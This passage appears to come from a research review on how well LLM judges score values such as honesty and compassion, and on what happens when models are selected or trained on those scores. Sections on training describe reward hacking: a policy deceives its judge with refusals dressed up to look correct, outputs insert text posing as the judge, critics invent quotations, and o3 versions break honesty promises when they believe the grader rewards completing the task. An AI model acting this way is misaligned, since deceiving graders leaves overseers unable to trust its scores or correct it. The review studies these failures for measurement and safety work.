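| Experts: honesty | 0.65 | 0.15 | (0.85) | |
| Experts: compassion | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.82) |

*Occupational Safety within Non-Routine Manufacturing Processes* (2025), a study of ergonomic assessments, lists Campbell and Fiske's rules for reading such a table. The reliabilities should be the highest figures, as they are here. The judge and the experts should agree when they score the same value, and they do, at 0.65 for honesty and 0.60 for compassion.

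Those two figures should exceed the correlations between one rater's honesty scores and the other's compassion scores, which are both 0.15. They should also exceed the correlation between honesty and compassion scores from the same rater, which is 0.30 for the judge, barely above the experts' 0.25. Honest answers may really be a little more compassionate than dishonest ones, and the judge seems to add almost no halo effect to that. This matrix supports reading the judge's scores as measures of two separate values.

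The next matrix has the same reliabilities, and the judge agrees with the experts exactly as well about each value.

| | Judge: honesty | Judge: compassion | Experts: honesty | Experts: compassion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: honesty | (0.90) | | | |
| Judge: compassion | 0.88 | (0.88) | | |
| Experts: honesty | 0.65 | 0.62 | (0.85) | |
| Experts: compassion | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.25 | (0.82) |

A developer who reported only the 0.65 and the 0.60 would see no difference between the two judges. But this judge's compassion scores predict the experts' honesty ratings (0.62) slightly better than they predict the experts' compassion ratings (0.60). Its own two scores correlate at 0.88, about as highly as noise permits. Dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities removes the effect of noise:

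judge: 0.88 / √(0.90 × 0.88) = 0.99

experts: 0.25 / √(0.85 × 0.82) = 0.30

The experts treat the two as separate, slightly overlapping values, while the judge scores both on how good the answer seems overall. A model trained on the judge's compassion score could therefore earn reward for anything that makes an answer look good.

If the experts' two ratings also correlated at 0.88, the table would be ambiguous. The two values might really occur together in these answers, or the experts might be subject to a halo effect too.

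### Verdicts that do not follow from the rubric

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. A judge compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model. The study's rubric had five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each criterion, the judge chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considered how much each criterion mattered for the question and gave an overall verdict on the same scale. The rubric included an instruction not to mix the criteria.

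To measure how far the overall verdict follows from the rubric, Feuer and colleagues fitted a regression:

overall verdict = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

The β values are the weights that best predict the judge's overall verdicts. R² is the share of the variance in those verdicts that the criteria explain, and 1 − R² is the unexplained share. A second version added squares and products of the criteria, in case the verdicts weren't a simple weighted sum. The second version was always better, so the table gives its results.

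| Judge | Explained by the criteria | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 39–40% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 10–13% | 87–90% |

The criteria were also hard to tell apart from their scores. Averaged over the four judges, most pairs correlated above 0.93. Conciseness was more distinct, but Feuer and colleagues found that this was partly because the judges ignored it in their overall verdicts.

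DeepSeek's overall verdicts were only weakly related to its scores on the criteria. This is a separate failure from the halo effect. A strong halo should make the overall verdict easy to predict from those scores, because they would all reflect the same impression.

Some of that gap may come from the method. Under the rubric, judges could weight the criteria differently for each question, while the regression uses one set of weights for all of them. This can't explain much of the gap if a judge's scores on the criteria are nearly identical within each verdict, since any weights would then give almost the same total. The software also failed to extract about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores on the criteria when the model did not reason first, and recorded them as "no preference". For GPT-4o-mini the figure was 0.06%.

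Feuer and colleagues also built an index of how well each criterion works. Part of it is a ratio that condenses discriminant evidence into one number:

ratio = average correlation between scores on two different criteria / √(average correlation within the one × average correlation within the other)

By convention, a ratio above 0.85 means the criteria are not distinct enough. Judges scored correctness, completeness and style consistently but often confused them. Safety did worse, largely because a third of GPT-3.5's safety verdicts were unusable, often just "N/A". The index also includes an internal-consistency coefficient, which is open to Zhu's objection to KR-20.

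Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into ratings like those used in chess. After this, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variance, so the final ranking looked orderly even though the verdicts behind it were not. Feuer and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can produce confident rankings that are largely noise. They recommend narrowing the objectives, checking whether the criteria separate, and reporting the uncertainty.

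The study covered one benchmark and one rubric, and all four judges date from 2024 or early 2025. No people rated the same answers on the five criteria, so there is no figure from experts to compare with the 0.93.

### When good qualities go together

A high correlation between a judge's scores on different criteria may reflect a real correlation in the answers. Wrong answers, for example, are often incomplete too. The models in Feuer and colleagues' basic setting ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that probably did worse on nearly everything, so even a perfect judge would have found high correlations there.

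Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate halo from real correlation in essay marking. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on the five competencies of a national exam. The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the judges. Human scores were also correlated, at 0.64 on average, so Sunkavalli used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. If the model predicts 120 points on every competency and a judge gives 160 on all five, the surplus shared by the five scores is that judge's halo. This measure would mostly miss an impression common to all the judges, because the model would count it as essay quality.

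When the judges and trained human raters scored the same two sets of English essays, the judges showed a weaker halo. On the first set, the typical judge's halo was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the human raters. On the second, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier, planned comparison had suggested that the judges' halo was at least as strong as the human raters', but it compared judges scoring Portuguese essays with people scoring English ones. Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whose halo is stronger, because the figures depend heavily on how one calibrates the model.

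Scoring each competency in a separate call roughly halved the halo of the cheaper judges, from 0.31 to 0.16. It may also make judges less accurate, as Dev and colleagues found when they split a rubric. When Feuer and colleagues had judges score criteria one at a time, the scores changed a lot but the order of the models stayed much the same.

A test designer can write answers in which honesty and compassion vary independently. For example, two answers tell a student that staying silent may harm the rest of the class, one kindly and one coldly. Two others falsely assure the student that nobody will be harmed, again one warmly and one coldly. With four such answers for each of 50 dilemmas, honesty and compassion are uncorrelated across the set, so a strong correlation between the judge's scores for the two values has to come from the judge.

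### Four principles of medical ethics

In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored separate ethical principles directly. They gave ten open models 400 clinical dilemmas, either with no ethical instructions or with one of three short constitutions. The nine other models scored every answer on four principles: autonomy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Each principle had three criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2.

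Without a constitution, the average score for beneficence was 1.89 out of 2, and it barely changed under any of the three constitutions. Scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed most. Yang and colleagues conclude that constitutions affect some principles and have almost no effect on others.

The models may really be that good at beneficence. Its criteria reward actionable advice that promotes people's welfare, and developers train assistants to give such advice. The judges may also score it too high. Their scores correlated at 0.76 with human ratings of 100 items, close to the 0.79 between the human raters. But this check pooled the four principles, so judges that overrated only beneficence could have passed it.

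The scale explains part of the pattern, because it stops at 2 and a score of 1.89 can rise by only 0.11. The table compares the baseline with a constitution based on World Health Organization guidance, which stresses autonomy and fair access. It averages the published scores of nine models and leaves out Llama-3-8B, whose scores collapsed. The last column shows each gain as a fraction of the largest gain possible, which is 2 minus the baseline score.

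| Principle | No constitution | WHO constitution | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | 1.897 | 1.922 | about a quarter |
| Non-maleficence | 1.782 | 1.823 | about a fifth |
| Autonomy | 1.653 | 1.787 | nearly two fifths |
| Justice | 1.368 | 1.581 | about a third |

Justice scores rose by more than eight times as many points as beneficence scores, but the two gains are much closer as shares of the possible gain. A single "good answer" factor could produce most of this pattern if justice is harder to score highly on.

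The judges did not always give beneficence high marks, however. Under the WHO constitution, Llama-3-8B's beneficence score fell from 1.78 to 1.37, and its other three scores fell too. Its answers may have become worse in every respect, or the judges may have let one bad impression lower all four scores.

Scores that move in opposite directions are better evidence that the judges distinguish the principles. Under a "first, do no harm" constitution, the same nine models' average score rose from 1.78 to 1.81 for non-maleficence and fell from 1.65 to 1.61 for autonomy. A more cautious adviser might well leave patients less choice, and a judge scoring only an overall impression could not raise one score while lowering the other. But the shifts are small and come without margins of error. A scale with more steps at the top and a human check for each principle would help show how much of the beneficence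 result comes from the models.

### Agreement on the total and on its parts

Researchers often check a judge by its agreement on the overall score. In *ValueBlindBench*, a benchmark about investing, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) show why this agreement can't support claims about a single dimension. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged, on six dimensions, the reasons AI agents gave for their trades. Before collecting data, Chang and colleagues decided to publish a claim only if the judges' agreement on it reached a weighted kappa of 0.4.

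Agreement on the overall score was 0.72, well above the threshold. Five of the six dimensions also passed, with agreement between 0.60 and 0.94. Agreement was only 0.20 on the sixth, constraint awareness, which covers whether an agent respects its limits on cash, positions and borrowing. If Chang and colleagues had checked only the overall score, they would have reported three statistically significant differences between agents on a dimension that the judges did not score consistently.

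The wording of the criterion was at least partly to blame. Chang and colleagues rewrote it to require explicit arithmetic for the top score and had GPT-5.5 rescore 120 of the cases. Qwen3 then replaced Claude at the top of the ranking on that dimension. Under the old, vague wording, agents had apparently scored higher for discussing their limits at length. Nobody has yet tested whether the new wording makes the three judges agree.

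All of these figures measure agreement among judges, with no human ratings for comparison, but the arithmetic applies to any total. If a moral helpfulness score combines six criteria, a developer cannot conclude from high agreement on the total which model respects autonomy more.

### What latent-variable models add

A correlation matrix leaves the reader to guess how much of each figure comes from the values and how much from the halo. Latent-variable models estimate this by treating each score as a sum of things that nobody observes directly. Kearns gives the basic form:

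x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of observed scores, f contains the unobserved factors, L contains the loadings (how strongly each score depends on each factor) and e is error. For the judge of honesty and compassion, the model might be

honesty score = 0.7 × honesty + 0.5 × overall impression + error

compassion score = 0.7 × compassion + 0.5 × overall impression + error

If all the variables have a variance of 1, the impression is unrelated to either value, and the two values correlate at 0.3, then the two scores correlate at

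0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40

More than half of that correlation is halo. A researcher has to estimate these loadings from data, and two values scored in two ways don't provide enough. If the experts also form an overall impression, the model has nine unknowns (four loadings on the values, four on the impressions and the correlation between the values) but only six correlations to estimate them from. Three values scored in three ways would give 36 correlations for 21 unknowns.

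In this form, the estimates also depend on the factors combining additively and on the errors having no shared cause that the model leaves out. The researcher chooses the number of factors and their names, and the same loadings would fit whether a factor was called "wisdom" or "fluency". To generalise from the sample, the researcher must also treat it as representative of some population. Kearns doubts that samples of language models are representative, because companies may release only the versions that do well and the available models change quickly.

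Value scores probably also need correcting for model size when researchers compare many models, because a larger model may write better answers whichever value the judge is scoring. Kearns describes an earlier study of 591 models in which one general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results, and argues that such factors largely stand in for model size. In Kearns's own approach, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores. This approach removed the dominant factor and fitted the data better by measures that penalise complexity.

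Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied Campbell and Fiske's reasoning to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. For each pair of benchmarks, they correlated the models' rankings and tested whether one latent trait or two better predicted the models' results on held-out questions. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often correlated weakly, perhaps because some are invalid or because their designers defined the concept differently. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks had the opposite problem, often correlating as strongly across the two concepts as within each. In some cases a shared format, such as multiple choice or free answers scored by an LLM judge, mattered more than a shared concept.

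One of their cases is BBQ, a test of social bias. When researchers score it for accuracy, its model rankings correlate more strongly with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models, so a model that has become better at reasoning could appear to have become less biased.

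## Selecting and training outputs on a judge's score

Researchers usually validate a judge on existing answers. Developers then use its scores to decide which answers people will see. They may generate 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, or train a model to write high-scoring answers. Both methods favor answers that the judge overrates, so a judge that scores ordinary answers accurately can still overrate the answers these methods produce.

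### The best of 100 answers

We can write any score as a sum:

score = value + error

Here value is how much the answer actually has the property, such as helping the student think. Error is everything else that affects the score, including eloquence and random noise. Suppose value and error are independent and normally distributed, and that scores correlate with value at 0.6. Value then accounts for 36% of the variance in scores (0.6 squared), and error accounts for the other 64%.

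If the judge scores 100 answers, the highest score is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's value is lower:

winner's value = correlation × winner's score = 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5

Selection has helped, because an answer 1.5 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 93% of answers. But a developer who assumes the score is accurate will expect 2.5 standard deviations, and the gap between expected and actual quality grows with the number of answers.

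| Answers to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The judge is also worse at ranking the highest-scoring answers, which matter most. Among the top 1%, the correlation between score and value falls from 0.6 to about 0.23, because these answers have similar scores but still differ widely in value. A validation study on randomly chosen answers would find a correlation of 0.6.

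### When large errors are too common

When errors are normally distributed, choosing from more answers always raises the winner's expected value. This result depends on very large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that the error exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³, while value is still normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The average value of the answers above a given score is then as follows.

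| Score above | Average value |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Answers whose true value is above 10 almost never occur, but the judge overrates one answer in 1,000 by more than 10. Nearly every answer that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary answer that the judge has greatly overrated, and stricter selection removes almost all of the gain.

Errors like these are called heavy-tailed: the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, the average value of the selected answers returns to the overall average as the required score rises. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, value keeps rising for as long as better answers exist. *On Goodhart's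 law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that with some heavy-tailed errors, a measure can even become negatively correlated with its goal.

It is unclear which case describes real judges. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models (models trained to output a score) and found that the rewards mostly looked light-tailed. But they doubt that the errors are independent of value, which the reassuring result requires.

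A scale from 0 to 9 limits the size of a judge's errors, but most answers with the top score can still be mistakes. Suppose one answer in 1,000 deserves a 9, and the judge mistakenly gives a 9 to one in 100. About ten of every eleven answers scored 9 are then mistakes. The reliability of top scores on a short scale depends on whether answers that wrongly get them are more common than excellent ones, and for a demanding value like wisdom they may well be.

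### How the gain rises and falls

Selection can only pick from the answers a model already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model, repeatedly scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of what scored well. If the judge overrates a rare kind of answer, training can make it common.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model against the proxies while tracking the gold score.

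They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, which is how far the distribution of a model's outputs has moved from where it started. If d is the square root of this divergence, the change in the gold score follows

best-of-n selection: gain = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

The α term is the benefit of following the proxy, and it is larger at first. The β term is the growing loss from the proxy's errors. Both terms depend on the proxy, and larger proxies had a smaller β. Under best-of-n selection, the net gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then shrinks.

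Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The divergence for best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for 100 answers, so d is 1.9 and the gain is 1.9 × (1 − 0.38) = 1.18. The gain peaks at 1.25, with about 1,400 answers. A developer would have to choose from almost 200 billion answers to lose the whole gain, because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, since each step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

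Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted results for up to 60,000. The gold score eventually fell, which shows that these proxies' scores were not simply the sum of value and independent, normally distributed error. Under that model, the gold score could only rise. Penalizing KL divergence, the usual precaution, had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

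Those curves do not specify how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization adds nothing. They likened the problem to choosing among normal random variables on the basis of noisy comparisons. With a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

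Because the achievable gain depends on log M, adding comparisons raises it slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the gain by only about 41%. Expert comparisons for a value are expensive, and few developers could afford even the first 1,000. However, the theory assumes that the proxy has no information beyond the comparisons. An LLM judge also draws on its general training, which could raise the limit or add errors.

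### Good agreement overall, poor choices within a question

A developer who picks the best of several answers is comparing answers to the same question. Validation studies often pool answers to many questions, which can make a judge look more useful for selection than it is.

Suppose nearly every thank-you note a model writes is good, while most of its answers about moral dilemmas are poor. If a judge and a panel of ethics teachers both notice this, their scores will correlate, even when the judge can't tell whether a plain or an eloquent answer to the same student is better.

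*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) compared GPT-5's scores with reference scores on 5,000 prompts that people had given to chatbots, with four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores.

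The practical measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that a judge achieves:

recovery = (judge's pick − random pick) / (best pick − random pick)

Each term is an average reference score. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, and it picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, versus 25% for random choice. Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a prompt | Recovery |
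|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The overall correlation exceeded the within-prompt correlation for every judge. GPT-5.2 did far better than the others, so a stronger judge can reduce the problem, although the reference scores are only a stand-in for quality.

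Test sets with obviously bad answers hide a judge's weakness at telling similar answers apart. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the main set, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, but the judge was no better at choosing among similar answers.

The problem arose partly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though some easy pairs inflated both recovery figures. But direct comparison did worse than separate scores when the judge had to choose among four answers on a fixed budget. Expected scores computed from token probabilities might break many ties with less computation, but Landesberg did not test them for this purpose.

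### Training on judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on judges' scores, which Landesberg did not do. They compared judges that write out their reasoning before scoring with judges that score immediately.

Their design follows that of Gao and colleagues. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b served as the gold-standard judge and scored answers from 0 to 9 on general quality, which included following instructions, helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some learned to output only the score. Others learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning, then received rewards for scores close to its own. The finished judges supplied the reward for training three small language models, and the gold-standard judge graded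 those models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

All the policies trained on non-reasoning judges ended in severe reward hacking. The training judge gave most of them the maximum score of 9, while the gold-standard judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger training judges led to a higher peak and a later fall, but neither they nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented the fall.

The judges' agreement with the gold standard on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. The table gives that agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

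| Training judge | Agreement on ordinary answers | Gold-standard scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitation | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, with imitation | 85.9 | Rose to high levels |
| 8B, reasoning, with imitation | 89.3 | Rose to high levels |

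The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking, and the one with the lowest did not, at least by the gold-standard judge's scores. A developer who had compared these judges only on existing answers could not have predicted which would lead to reward hacking in training.

More reasoning also helped. Judges trained on short reasoning, about 43 tokens on average, led to worse reward hacking than judges trained on reasoning of about 200 tokens. Judges that wrote almost 1,000 tokens produced the best results.

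Although reasoning judges solved the problem by the study's own standard, Liu and colleagues found that a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge. It refused ordinary requests and surrounded its refusals with text that made them look correct. All of the more than 100 outputs they inspected followed this pattern. The policy's scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then jumped, probably when it learned this strategy.

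The researchers rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times, including with rules against this trick, but the judge still gave the outputs high scores. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing questions of Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues studied, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's outputs to those of a Gemini baseline about 90% of the time. That ranked a small model from 2024 above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. Arena-Hard-V2 uses different prompts and direct comparisons instead of single scores, so the policy had not just learned one judge's quirks.

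As a safeguard, developers often check the training judge against a reference judge, a stronger judge or panel that they keep out of training. GPT-4.1 was in effect such a judge, and it missed a problem that people spotted as soon as they read the outputs. The other two policies scored lower on Arena-Hard-V2, and this particular trick may not work on stronger judges. Still, a policy much weaker than the judge found the trick without any instruction to look for one.

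The judge in this study scored general quality, and a refusal to write an essay is plainly a failure by that standard. A policy trained on scores for moral helpfulness could exploit its judge's errors less visibly. It might first learn to write eloquently, which the judge in the cheating case already overrates, and then to add claims that it has weighed both sides carefully, and a person skimming 100 such answers might not notice anything wrong.

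### Adding a critic

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a judge's mistakes matter so much in training because the reward has the same blind spots as the judge, and the policy learns to exploit them. One possible remedy is to add a second model that identifies what the judge missed.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model answered each problem and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only for measurement.

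In the baseline, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether the answer was right. The policy learned to use an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed and to insert text that seemed to come from the judge itself. Such text appeared in about 90% of its outputs less than a third of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

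In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. The critic's reward fell as the solver's rose, so that when the solver received 0.75, the critic received 0.25. The judge stayed accurate much longer, and the policy's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
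| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge and training on the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45

The improvement in peak accuracy is modest, and Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important. A developer without true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so can't tell when to stop training. The timing matters less if accuracy stays near its peak.

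The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing longer and longer critiques, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, critics used bold type and emphatic claims. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations from the solution. A rebuttal by the solver helped with this weaker judge, although it had made no difference with the standard one.

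Debate may be harder to use for values than for mathematics, where a critic can point to a step that fails and a judge can check it. A critic could make the true and useful point that the eloquent answer would fit a question about a job offer almost as well. But the judge might be just as persuaded by a critic who says the plain answer treats a frightened student like a legal case. Kenton and colleagues accept that plausible arguments may be much harder to distinguish from sound ones when there is no objective answer. Explaining why some advice is unwise might also take more than 150 words.

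A test of debate on values would need a substitute for the true answers. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger LLM judge that developers keep out of training. This may not be enough, since Liu and colleagues' policy deceived two such judges. Expert ratings of new samples, collected throughout training, would be a safer standard, at least for values on which the experts agree.

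### When the reward is a value

Developers already train models on LLM judges' scores for values, mostly in character training, which teaches a model to follow a written constitution. Few published studies check the result without using another LLM judge.

In their study with the rule about cheeses, Khursheed and colleagues trained the model first on synthetic documents about its constitution, then on example answers that followed the constitution, and finally on the judge's reward for 60 steps.

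Training succeeded most clearly on the rules that are easiest to check. The trained models almost always made the choice that the constitution favours between two cheeses, or between an American and a foreign company (another rule told the model to be pro-American), while the original model rarely did. Anyone can count these choices, so this evidence does not depend on an LLM judge's scores.

Results were mixed on the more abstract rules. On a benchmark of lying, the models lied less after the first two stages, but after the last stage, which used the judge's reward, they lied about as often as the original model. On a test of harmful actions by agents, two of the three versions did somewhat worse than the original model and the third did about the same. The models cheated less on simple tasks that stated how the answer would be graded, but not on a harder programming test. The judge may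 have rewarded answers that sounded honest on questions about honesty, with little effect elsewhere. But the last stage also included mathematics and programming problems, so the judge may not have caused the lost progress on lying.

The judge's reward also gave limited protection against a competing reward. Khursheed and colleagues next rewarded the models for answering harmful requests in a particular disguise. Character training slowed the change, but after 120 steps the models gave harmful answers to these requests about as often as a model without character training. The rate still reached 65% when the constitution judge kept scoring answers to some of the other prompts during this training. Before most of their harmful answers, the models reasoned that their rules did not cover the request.

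Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, did more to check their results with people. They trained models to draft an answer, criticise it against a set of principles and revise it. LLM judges rewarded a model when its revision beat its draft and when its draft beat the original model's answer. The principles came from people's statements about what they want from AI, and the models had to follow principles they had not seen in training.

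The researchers used OpenAI judges in training and Claude Opus 4.8 for the evaluation, so that the final judge would not share preferences specific to the OpenAI model family. They also hired 162 people to compare answers from one of the models. The majority of annotators chose the trained model in 85.3% of all comparisons, and Claude chose it in 91.3%. Claude may have slightly overstated the improvement, but the annotators also found the trained model better.

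This is the strongest evidence here that training on a judge of principles can produce something people recognise, but it has limits. The annotators were online workers without special expertise, and their agreement with one another ranged from 52% to 73%. The revised answers were about twice as long as those of the main rival method, though the advantage largely remained when the researchers compared only answers of similar or shorter length. The researchers left out legal questions because they had trouble validating the judge on them. Many of the principles, such as being friendly or presenting information accessibly, are also easier to recognise than wisdom.

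A value that has a formula is much easier to check. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained models to dislike financial risk to an exact degree:

usefulness of x dollars = −exp(−0.01x)

An agent with this preference values a coin flip for $100 at about $38, so it should accept a certain $39 instead but refuse $37. The researchers wrote a constitution describing such an agent and trained a model to answer as if it had read the constitution. They could calculate the correct choice for every gamble, so they needed no LLM judge for training or the main test.

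The calculation also showed that one 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had become cautious as intended, was too cautious every time on gambles close to the correct threshold. It had apparently learned the familiar idea of caution instead of the defined one. An LLM judge told to reward "risk aversion" might have missed the mistake and given those answers full marks.

No formula exists for moral helpfulness, but people can verify parts of it. A developer could test a policy on moral dilemmas that each have one important fact hidden in the background material, then count how often it tells the user that fact. If the judge's scores rise during training but the count does not, the policy is improving at something other than telling users important facts.

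### Learning to side with the grader

Rewarding a policy for honesty can make it more honest or make it better at predicting which answers the grader will score highly. As long as the grader rewards honest answers, both kinds of policy give the same answers and earn the same scores. Their answers differ only when the grader's scoring departs from what the developer intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such a difference by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If the two copies then behave differently in the same situation, and each does what its grader rewards, the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

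The researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which was for capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, a model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could complete a programming task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
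|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was much more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty, and much less honest when it believed otherwise. The results of an ordinary honesty test would therefore depend heavily on what the model believed its grader wanted. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on harmless matters such as code style, though the strength of this trend varied by test.

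Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. These versions shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

None of these models learned from a judge that scored values, and developers normally add safety training that these versions of o3 lacked, so it is unclear whether a reward for wisdom or honesty has the same effect. To help find out, a developer could use the same method to teach one copy of a policy that its judge rewards plain, useful advice and another that its judge rewards comforting eloquence, then ask both the student's question. If only the first copy mentions the course's reporting rules, the policy has learned to tailor its advice to its judge, and its high score for moral helpfulness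 is weak evidence of how it would advise a student when it does not expect to be graded.

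## Training on rubric scores

Developers can reward a policy for meeting the criteria in a rubric, instead of for an overall score, if they worry that it will learn to get higher scores from the judge by writing eloquently.

### The share of criteria met

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

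Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not. The earlier rubric for the student's question gives 3 points each for a relevant fact, an option between reporting and silence, and a way to check for favouritism. The plain answer meets all three criteria and scores 9/9 = 1, while the eloquent answer meets none and scores 0. If the judge mistakes "listen to your conscience" for a check on favouritism, the eloquent answer scores 3/9, or about 0.33.

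Gunjal and colleagues wanted an alternative to reward models trained on people's preferences, because these models tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. People can inspect a rubric to see what earns the reward, and an impressive tone doesn't meet any criterion by itself.

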